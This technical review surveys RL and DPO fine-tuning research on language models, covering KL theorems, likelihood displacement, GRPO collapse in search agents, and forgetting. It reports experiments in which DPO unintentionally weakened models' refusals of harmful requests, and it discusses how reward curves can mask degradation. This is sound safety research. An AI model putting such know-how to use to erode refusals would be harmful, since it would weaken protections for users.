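Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that under certain conditions on-policy training ends at the policy π that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \Pi \;\text{ and }\; \pi \in P^*,$$

where π₀ is the starting model, *P*\* is the set of policies that always answer correctly, and Π is the set of policies the model can represent. In words, RL finds the perfect solution closest to where it started.

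The proof alternates two steps. The first discards the current model's wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their existing proportions, which gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current model. The second moves the model as close as possible to that distribution. In the earlier example with tokens A to D, suppose B and C are both correct, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15. The first step raises these to 2/3 and 1/3, a KL divergence of 0.80 from the starting distribution. Supervised training on examples that always used C would lead to a divergence of 1.90.

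Real policy gradient does not complete the second step. It makes one small update and samples again, and each update raises B's logit twice as much as C's because B is twice as likely. If training adjusts the logits directly in many small updates, B has a probability of 0.94 and C only 0.05 by the time the model is right 99% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.98. The smallest KL divergence possible at that success rate is 0.74, according to a formula in *Denser ≠ Better* (2026). In this example RL stays fairly close to the start but does not find the closest solution.

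Other conditions of the theorem fail for language models too. The theorem is stated for convex families, in which any mixture of two policies in the family also belongs to it, but the proof relies on an exponential family, which usually lacks that property. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not form an exponential family. The proof also assumes that every policy gives every answer some probability and that at least one policy always answers correctly. These assumptions can't both be true if wrong answers exist, so training can approach a perfect policy but never reach it.

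For safety, the larger gap is that the theorem measures distance only on the training prompts. A model can stay close to the original on maths and still move away from it on harmful requests. *RL Forgets!* (2026) bounds forgetting by a KL divergence measured on the old task's prompts, which maths training never samples. Shenfeld and colleagues found in experiments that the KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting, but say they have no mechanism for this. The link may also depend on the starting model. In a toy model in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), RL could forget more than SFT when the starting distribution had one peak, and less when it had several.

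Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, address safety directly, for RL with KL anchoring of strength β. They divide a model's possible outputs into paths, each with a chance *g* of earning the reward and a chance *s* of being safe. The exact optimum multiplies each path's original probability by *w* = exp(*g*/β) and rescales the total to 1. The change in the safety rate then satisfies

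$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\big| \;\le\; \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]} .$$

If safety and reward are independent on a prompt, the covariance is zero and the safety rate does not change.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. If both responses earn the same reward, the refusal rate stays at 90%. If only compliance earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, the refusal rate falls to 55%. Cho and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model with a β of 0.001, at which the optimal refusal rate in this example would be almost zero. They also give a worst-case bound for when independence fails, but here it only limits the change in the safety rate to 3, and a rate can't change by more than 1.

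Cho and colleagues suggest a reward of zero outside the target task, which satisfies independence there because a constant reward has no covariance with anything. But their theorem then assumes that training finds the best policy for each prompt separately. This assumption excludes the interference in question, since maths updates in a real model change weights that also produce refusals. The training objective does not constrain behaviour on other prompts, because it averages the reward and the KL penalty over training prompts only. If those include no harmful requests, a model could answer harmful requests in any way and still be optimal. Cho and colleagues' measurements, in which RL left harmfulness nearly unchanged, are therefore better evidence for retention than the theorem.

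### Why the theorems do not single out penalties

Both theorems describe the policy that training ends with, and subtracting a baseline from the rewards does not change that policy. Shenfeld and colleagues write their proof for rewards of 1 and 0, which involve no penalties. They extend it to GRPO by noting that using advantages does not change the expected direction of the gradient. In Cho and colleagues' result, adding a constant *c* to every reward multiplies every path's weight by exp(*c*/β), and rescaling the weights removes that factor. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the same form of optimum for rewards in general. Rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure therefore lead to the same policy as rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure.

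Rewarding correct maths answers and penalising wrong ones give the same expected update when the samples are fresh. By the first-order formula, a single step of either therefore has the same expected effect on a refusal, however large the inner product is.

Random noise is a possible exception. In Springer and colleagues' analysis, the loss of safety grows with the square of the distance the model moves in sensitive directions. Random steps average to zero, but their expected squared distance from the start grows with each step. If penalties make updates noisier, they could therefore weaken refusals even when their average effect is zero. But removing penalties by dropping the baseline usually makes updates noisier still, because the baseline is there to reduce noise.

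## Experiments in which penalties lowered the odds of good answers

When a model represents two answers in similar ways, penalising one can make the other less likely too. Researchers call this likelihood displacement when the other answer is the one the training was meant to encourage. The clearest evidence that it can damage a safety behaviour comes from an experiment that used DPO to try to make two models refuse more often.

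### DPO training that weakened refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) started with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two answers to every harmful request in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a general reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind. They held back 15% of the requests for testing and trained the models on the rest with DPO.

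The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the held-out requests. Choosing at random between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences do not explain the falls.

For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO usually penalised one refusal while preferring another. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. For example, if the preferred refusal starts at −10 and the rejected one at −12, and training moves them to −14 and −30, the gap grows from 2 to 16. The loss improves, although the preferred refusal is now about 55 times less likely. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and in this experiment much of it went to answers that complied.

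The penalised refusals may be only part of the cause. The researchers also trained each model on only the pairs with two refusals, and separately on only the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped both times. Training on the non-refusal pairs penalised no refusals, but every pair presented a compliant answer to a harmful request as the preferred one, which could weaken refusals by itself.

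### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with one-word answers. After brief SFT on the preferred word, they ran DPO and recorded the largest fall in that word's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

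When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This was benign because variants such as lower-case "yes" became more likely instead. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". The worst shifts tended to happen when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

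This happens because of how a model computes logits. A token's logit is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises any other token's logit to the extent that its own vector points in that direction.

In an invented example, each word has two numbers, one for agreement and one for plainness. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels what the two negative words have in common and leaves (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" disagrees more strongly. A step of (1, 1) lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The example leaves out the changes training also makes to the output vectors, which help "No" directly.

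For longer answers, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2 .$$

*H*⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the preferred answer, and *H*⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the answers are more alike. If *H*⁺ is (3, 1) and *H*⁻ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If *H*⁻ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10. The formula simplifies an exact expression in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient. The researchers found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to one.

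They tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. On the first dataset, the ranking by CHES score matched the ranking by displacement exactly, and training on the least similar pairs made the preferred answers more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden states alone predicted displacement.

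Longer rejected answers raise the CHES score by adding more terms, so the researchers corrected for length before using the score to filter the refusal data. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and DPO on those pairs raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answers also kept refusal rates from falling, though it raised them less than filtering did.

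Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have the lowest similarity scores. They also give the clearest training signal about refusing, so filtering may have helped both by removing pairs whose answers were harmfully similar and by leaving more informative labels. A further test used answers from a range of other models, labelled by people. DPO on those pairs made the preferred answers more likely and did not weaken refusals.

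This experiment shows neither direct nor collateral erosion, because the training objective favoured refusals over compliance and refusing was the behaviour being trained. Penalising some refusals made other refusals to the same kind of prompt less likely. RL on mathematics penalises failed solutions, which have much less in common with refusals in their hidden states and wording. Unlike in most RL, the models also wrote their answers only once, before training, and DPO kept reusing them as the models changed.

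### Correct maths answers under GRPO

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for the same effect in GRPO, which trains on recent samples. They use the term "lazy likelihood displacement" for cases in which the likelihood of correct answers falls or rises by less than a small threshold. This wider definition includes cases where penalties cancel most of the benefit of a reward without reversing it.

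The researchers tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a standard set of competition problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on harder ones. Each model answered every question eight times, and the researchers kept only the questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each remaining question, they made one GRPO update, measured the average change in log-probability of the sampled correct answers, and restored the original weights. They then repeated the test with all negative advantages set to zero.

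Ordinary GRPO made correct answers less likely on a substantial share of the DeepSeek model's questions. For the two Qwen models, correct answers to many questions became only slightly more likely. Removing the penalties made the gains considerably larger, and several times larger for many of the worst-affected questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, correct answers to some questions rose more in likelihood with the penalties than without them.

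The questions with the smallest gains had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. One problem was to count the odd numbers that are also primes below 30, of which there are nine. A failed attempt took the right approach and listed the primes correctly, but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers and so counted eight. GRPO penalised every token in that attempt, including those in the correct steps. The tokens that most held back the correct answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which a correct solution also needs.

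GRPO's weighting can make this worse on easy questions. If seven of eight answers are correct and the trainer divides by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. A mistake on a question the model usually solves is also more likely to be a small slip in an otherwise good solution. The heaviest penalties may therefore often fall on the answers most like the correct ones, though this is an inference from the formula.

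Deng and colleagues extended the DPO theorem to groups of answers. The resulting score adds up the similarity between the hidden states of correct and wrong answers, weighted by how alike the model's prediction errors are, and subtracts the similarity among the correct answers. It identified five of the ten worst-affected questions for the DeepSeek model and six of the ten for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. A random ranking would have found about two in each case, so similarity accounts for a good part of the effect, but far from all of it.

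Even so, removing the penalties did not produce a better model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 19.1% on five maths tests before training, 41.1% after GRPO and 39.8% after training on rewarded samples alone. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that caused most displacement gave 41.9%. The differences between the trained models are small, but they don't support the idea that penalties did more harm than good.

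One reason is that the one-update test tracks only the correct answers in the batch. An update that only rewards those answers will raise their probability most. But the model's chance of solving the problem also depends on correct answers it did not sample, and a penalty on a wrong answer can make those more likely too.

### Search agents that collapse

The consequences can be much worse when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, studied models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model writes a query, reads the retrieved passages, and either searches again or answers. The reward depends on the final answer, and the trainer excludes the retrieved text from the update.

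The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. With ordinary GRPO, the reward of all four fell to zero within 300 steps. They divide the course of a typical run into three phases:

| Phase | Likelihood of correct answers | Reward | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about step 60 | Nearly constant | Rising | Stable |
| Steps 60 to 120 | Slowly falling | Still rising | Stable |
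| After about step 120 | Falling sharply | Starts to decline, then collapses | Growing until they explode |

The theorem behind their explanation shows that a correct action can lose probability if the wrong answers have hidden states similar to those of the correct ones and the model assigns the wrong answers low probability. The low probability matters because a penalty produces a larger gradient on an improbable token. The gradient on the token's logit is 0.95 when its probability is 0.05, but only 0.01 when its probability is 0.99.

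A search agent can often begin with a good query, retrieve the right documents and still give the wrong answer. The researchers counted the first query in a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. By step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct query, and GRPO penalised those queries along with the mistakes that followed. The likelihood of the first action also fell faster than that of the second.

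Retrieved text contributes to the second condition because it is often unlike anything the model would write, which makes the model less certain of what to write next. In the 3B and 7B chat models, each additional round of searching lowered the likelihood of the model's response.

Deng and colleagues describe the outcome as a "death spiral" in which displacement lowers the model's confidence and less probable answers produce larger gradients, which cause more displacement. To check whether the effect grew during training, they repeated the one-update test on checkpoints of the 3B chat model. Between steps 120 and 140, correct answers became less likely for more than half of the questions tested. The model's output also became more random, while the length of its responses and the share of its searches that were valid hardly changed. Eventually its first actions turned into meaningless tokens.

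They then added a loss term that applies only when an update makes an action less likely in an attempt that scored at or above the group average. Without this term, one training run of a 3B model collapsed at about step 200. A weak version delayed the collapse by about 20 steps, and a version twenty times as strong prevented it for at least 500 steps. This is stronger evidence than the curve alone because it shows that protecting the likelihood of good answers is enough to keep training stable. It does not show what starts the decline, because the term would also slow a decline with another cause.

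Other researchers have blamed the collapse on small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model, or on unlikely wrong answers alone. Deng and colleagues object that neither explains why proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL method, stays fairly stable on the same task. PPO also penalises samples, but it uses a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer, so it can give a good first query a different advantage from the bad answer that follows. This comparison suggests that the collapse comes more from GRPO's practice of penalising every part of a trajectory equally than from penalties in general.

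The middle phase may matter more for safety than the collapse, because a developer would discard a model that produces nonsense. In the middle phase, the correct answers lost probability for about 60 steps while the reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong.

### Training on penalised samples alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* found that a model trained only with penalties did well, which would be unexpected if penalties regularly destroyed good answers. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems with eight answers to each. One run updated the model only on correct answers and another only on wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the model found at least one correct answer in a given number of tries, on test problems of the same kind and on AIME 2025, a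 harder competition.

| Training | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Rewarded samples only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalised samples only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

With one try per problem, training with penalties alone scored within a point of the standard methods on the test problems. With 256 tries, it did at least as well as any other method here, while training on rewarded samples alone left the model worse than before on the test problems. The AIME figures are less certain because each problem is worth 3.3 points. The randomness of the model's output stayed near its original level under penalties alone but fell quickly under rewards alone.

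A similar pattern appeared in Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning and was trained with its reasoning mode off. Penalties alone raised its single-try accuracy to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% the untrained model reached with reasoning on. Rewards alone did not improve accuracy. The model evidently had the skill already, and penalising failures was enough to bring it out.

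*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* gives three reasons why penalties left so much intact. The probability of a token the model is nearly certain of, such as an ordinary piece of grammar, changes little even when the token appears in a wrong answer. The probability taken from a penalised token goes mainly to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. Once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, the penalties on that problem stop. However, performance declined noticeably when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of gradient steps. Including the correct answers at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline.

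Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, that the success depended on the model. They repeated the comparison on three models over 300 training steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved with either kind of sample alone, though less than with both. Qwen3-8B-Base's reward fluctuated without lasting progress when it was trained with penalties alone, and the model began to produce garbled text. The researchers attribute this to penalties repeatedly moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones appear.

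Training with rewards alone caused a different failure in that model, which learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. Its reward dropped sharply before recovering. The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned to reason through SFT on a larger model's answers. Training it on only rewarded or only penalised samples damaged its reasoning, and only training on both improved it steadily.

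The third result is the most relevant to behaviours learned in earlier training, because this model's reasoning came from SFT, as many refusals do. Training with only penalties eroded that reasoning, but so did training with only rewards. The comparison with refusals is limited, though, because reasoning was the skill being trained, while a refusal would not appear in the training samples.

### Changing the balance between rewards and penalties

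Most training uses both rewarded and penalised samples, so a more practical test varies their relative weight. Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of one kind by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their absolute size. Giving rewarded samples half the weight of penalised ones produced the best accuracy on held-out problems. Heavier penalties kept the output more varied but slowed learning. They also widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the generating and training software, which can make a run unstable.

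Decugis and colleagues express the balance as positive and negative gradient mass. The positive mass is the weight on each correct answer multiplied by the share of answers that are correct, and the negative mass is the same product for wrong answers. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct. In GRPO without division by the standard deviation, both masses are 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If a trainer instead gives correct answers a weight of 0.1 and wrong answers a weight of 1, as in the remedy for long training above, the positive mass is 0.025 and the negative mass is 0.75, thirty times as large. If three quarters of the answers are later correct, the ratio falls to about three.

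In the programming experiments described earlier, Decugis and colleagues changed this balance without changing which problems training emphasised most. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had already been through SFT on worked solutions in programming and maths. The table compares four versions of the model on new programming problems and on AIME 2024, a maths competition that the RL stage did not train for.

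| Weight on penalties | Programming, 1 try | Programming, 100 tries | AIME 2024, 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 15.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 |
| None | 29.4 | 55.8 | not given |
| Balanced | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 |

Leaving out the penalties lowered the score on a single programming try by eight points. With fresh samples and unlimited data, the unpenalised and balanced versions would have had the same expected update, so the gap comes from the conditions of real training, which here favoured penalties. On a single try, the differences between balanced and doubled penalties are within the margin of error. With 100 programming tries, the balanced version scored two points higher, well outside that margin. The doubled version also took about 40,000 steps to reach its best result, compared with 20,000 for the balanced one.

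The maths column also qualifies the researchers' statement that strong penalties make a model forget behaviour learned in SFT. The model had learned competition maths in SFT, and its maths score rose by about ten points with doubled penalties, even though the RL stage contained only programming. Penalties of this strength therefore did not make it forget how to solve maths problems. This is little evidence about refusals, because reasoning about maths has a lot in common with reasoning about programs.

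The right balance between rewards and penalties also depended on the model. Decugis and colleagues found that the hidden states of correct answers were more concentrated than those of wrong ones, so rewards kept pushing the 7B model in the same few directions. Extra penalties counteracted this, but too many caused the updates to collapse into a single direction that no longer separated successes from failures. The researchers therefore used a stronger bias towards penalties for the 7B model than for a 32B one.

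### How both sets of results can hold

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. A particular correct answer can become less likely while the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a model has two correct answers to a problem, each with a probability of 0.30, and is wrong the rest of the time. If training leaves it with five correct answers, including the original two, each with a probability of 0.15, the original answers have lost half their probability, but accuracy has risen from 60% to 75%. Negative-only training should have roughly this effect because it keeps output varied. The same effect would also explain how the search agents earned more reward for a while as their correct answers became less likely.

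Whether a penalty does lasting harm depends partly on how much the good and bad answers have in common. In the maths experiments, shared steps usually appear in rewarded attempts too, so the rewards offset some of the penalties. A search agent's failed and successful attempts may begin with almost the same query, and the model's confidence in that query is lower because each later action depends on unfamiliar text. In the refusal pairs, the preferred and rejected answers often differed only in wording, so the penalty applied to nearly everything that made the preferred answer a refusal.

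A second difference is how stale the samples became. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* split each batch of 1,024 prompts into groups of 256, which gives four updates before the model generates new answers. Tang and colleagues split 512 prompts into groups of 32, which gives sixteen. Their last updates therefore used answers from a more outdated version of the model, which may help explain why penalties alone did worse in the later study, although the models and problems differed too.

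Stale samples cannot fully explain displacement. Deng and colleagues found it after a single update on new maths answers. Decugis and colleagues allowed samples up to 30 steps old, and the version of their method that kept total rewards and penalties equal still improved the model. They also limited the size of each update by clipping. Both measures reduce the damage from old samples.

Short experiments can also miss harm from penalties. Stopping the search agents' training at step 100 would have shown rising reward and no sign of trouble. Training on wrong maths answers alone also looked successful until it had run for hundreds of steps. A one-update test, on the other hand, can detect displacement that later updates would have corrected.

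Apart from the DPO experiment, these studies all measured performance on mathematics, programming, science questions or factual search, and none measured refusal rates or honesty. They make it plausible that RL could weaken refusals through displacement, but mainly where the penalised samples are refusals or closely resemble them.

Ordinary GRPO could create that situation on prompts graded for general quality. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in all four of its answers, and a grader scores them 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 because one is slightly better written. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 for the best answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if one answer had been right and three wrong. Three good refusals would receive full-sized penalties over a difference in style. If the trainer drew fresh samples and the grader scored compliance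 lower, training would soon correct any drift towards compliance. If the trainer kept reusing the same four answers, the conditions would be close to those in which Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall.

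## Forgetting with and without penalised samples

Most of the experiments so far measured how penalties affect the task a model is being trained on, but refusals usually fall outside that task. A more relevant test would train a model with and without penalised samples, then measure skills the training data didn't cover. Shenfeld and colleagues ran such a test while investigating why RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

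### Four methods on one set of chemistry questions

RL differs from SFT in where the training answers come from and in whether training pushes any of them down. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two features by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Rewarded answers only | Rewarded and penalised answers |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
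| Offline | SFT | SimPO |

Offline training is off-policy training on a fixed set of answers from another source. For SFT, the researchers used correct answers from GPT-4o, a larger model. 1–0 REINFORCE gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0, so the model in effect learns to imitate its own correct answers as it generates them. GRPO also penalises wrong answers.

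SimPO trains on pairs of answers, as DPO does, but without a reference model. For a correct answer *y*₊ and a wrong answer *y*₋ from another model, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x) - 1\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, and each pair pushes the correct answer up and the wrong one down with equal weight. The researchers chose SimPO because a simpler combination of raising correct answers and lowering wrong ones was unstable to train.

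They measured forgetting on six benchmarks outside the training task. HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense, MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. These benchmarks cover format-following and a narrow part of honesty, but not refusals.

GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE behaved alike and kept more of the earlier skills than SimPO and SFT, which also behaved alike. The forgetting therefore depended on where the answers came from, not on whether training included penalised samples.

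The researchers trained each method with a range of learning rates and other settings and compared the best trade-offs they found, which let them compare forgetting at equal chemistry accuracy. The experiment falls short of an ideal test of penalties mainly because it did not include a safety test.

The match between GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE is also roughly what the algebra predicts. The version of GRPO in this experiment sampled 64 answers to each question and did not divide by answer length or by the standard deviation, so its expected update on fresh samples is 63/64 of the 1–0 REINFORCE update. Noise or the Adam optimiser could still have made the results differ, but the experiment suggests that neither had much effect here.

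These conditions favoured penalties. The trainer used each batch at most twice, so the samples were never very old. The case against penalties is stronger for RL on off-policy samples, which Shenfeld and colleagues say they did not study. The comparison also covers only one task and one small model, and the researchers present it as curves fitted to the best runs, which could hide a difference of a point or two.

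### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence of the trained model π from the original model π₀, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

The divergence depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the original model gave a certain answer 30% of the time and the trained model gives it 0.3% of the time. In this order, the answer adds 0.30 × ln(100), or about 1.4, to the divergence. In the opposite order, which their theorem about RL uses, it adds almost nothing. The measure used here is sensitive to answers the model has stopped giving, so heavy penalties on common answers ought to raise it.

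Testing the idea thoroughly with language models would have cost too much, so the researchers used a toy problem. They trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For the digit task, the network named a digit, and any digit of the same parity as the handwritten one counted as correct. The researchers then continued training the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

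Across about 500 runs per method, one curve described the relation between KL divergence and forgetting for both RL and SFT. It had an R-squared of 0.96, meaning it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL divergence computed in the opposite direction reached 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations did little better. In the language models, the same kind of curve had an R-squared of 0.71, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates.

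In a further run on the toy problem, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, then trained it on those labels with SFT. It forgot less than it did under RL. In another run, they used SFT to imitate a network that RL had already trained, and the copy matched that network in both accuracy and forgetting. SFT penalises no samples, so these results suggest that penalties affect forgetting only through the behaviour they lead to.

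A later comparison in *Retaining by Doing* found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, or an R-squared of about 0.27 for a straight line. In some pairs of runs, the run with the higher divergence caused less forgetting. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks after a run with a KL divergence of 3.0, but only 6.2 points after a run with a divergence of 47.8. The calculation pooled tasks whose typical KL values differ greatly and estimated each value from 100 examples, both of which may have weakened the correlation. Still, a low KL divergence on maths problems would be weak evidence that a model's refusals are intact.

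### A comparison that included safety tests

The main experiments in *Retaining by Doing* are more relevant to the safety question. The researchers trained two Llama and two Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. They included the safety sets because fine-tuning often erodes safety.

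They first compared GRPO with SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and SFT forgot more. To test whether GRPO's advantage estimates explained the difference, they also ran REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, which penalises no samples. The first figure in each table cell is the change on the trained task, and the second is the average change on the other five, both in percentage points.

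| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

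On IFEval, GRPO forgot less than REINFORCE, by 4.3 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen, even though it learned slightly more in the Llama run and three times as much in the Qwen run. On MMLU and Countdown, the two were within a point of each other. If penalties eroded other skills, GRPO should have forgotten more than REINFORCE.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, each model was trained for two passes through the data, so the models ended with different task scores. On Countdown, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, so the REINFORCE model had much less opportunity to forget. Second, the GRPO runs used KL anchoring, which made little difference in most settings but mattered for Llama models trained on IFEval. If the REINFORCE runs lacked it, anchoring could account for part of the 4.3-point gap.

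The larger problem for safety is that the results don't give separate scores for the two safety sets, which are averaged with three other tests. GRPO's average drop of 0.2 points for Qwen on IFEval could mean that nothing changed, but it would also result from a loss of 5 points on each safety set and a gain of 3 points on each of the other tests. The small average drops make a collapse of safety unlikely, but they can't rule out moderate erosion.

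The same paper reports runs with no penalised samples, in which Qwen models were trained only on correct answers from different sources. When the answers all came from the original model before training, the trained model forgot a great deal. When the model being trained wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it reached about the same task accuracy or better, with little or no forgetting. Old samples can therefore cause forgetting even when training only rewards them. This complicates the case against penalties on old samples, because the forgetting may be due more to the samples' age than to the penalties.

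### The claim that advantages protect earlier skills

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They also found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but they attributed this to the form of the advantage, which is how RL scores answers.

Their critics describe the claim differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as the claim that RL benefits from negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* describes it as the claim that a particular way of estimating the advantage has a regularising effect, meaning that it keeps the model from changing unnecessarily. The difference matters because a trainer could penalise wrong answers without using that estimate, for example by giving each one a fixed reward of −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 with no baseline remove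 both the penalties and the group average, so experiments with them bear on both versions of the claim.

Both replies found that RL can resist forgetting without penalties or a baseline, which is good evidence that neither is necessary. Penalties and baselines may still have an effect, and the IFEval results in *Retaining by Doing* are consistent with a modest protective one.

Such an effect could arise from the way advantages are calculated. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in all five of its attempts. With a group average as the baseline, every advantage is zero, so the model does not change. With rewards of 1 and no baseline, training pushes up all five answers at full weight, and the extra noise could erode other skills over a long run. This explanation is an inference, and neither reply tests it.

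The dispute also stems from different settings. Lai and colleagues studied multimodal models in continual training, while the experiments in the replies used text models trained on one task at a time. Even if Lai and colleagues are right, their argument counts against the idea that penalties erode earlier behaviours, because it treats RL's advantages as a source of protection.

### Forgetting from successful answers alone

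If forgetting required penalties, a model that only imitates good answers should not forget. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They ran GRPO on logic puzzles, maths and programming and saved every trajectory with a positive advantage. They then trained the original model by SFT on those trajectories, either in the order GRPO had produced them or in a random order. Both runs used the same answers, once each, and the same training settings.

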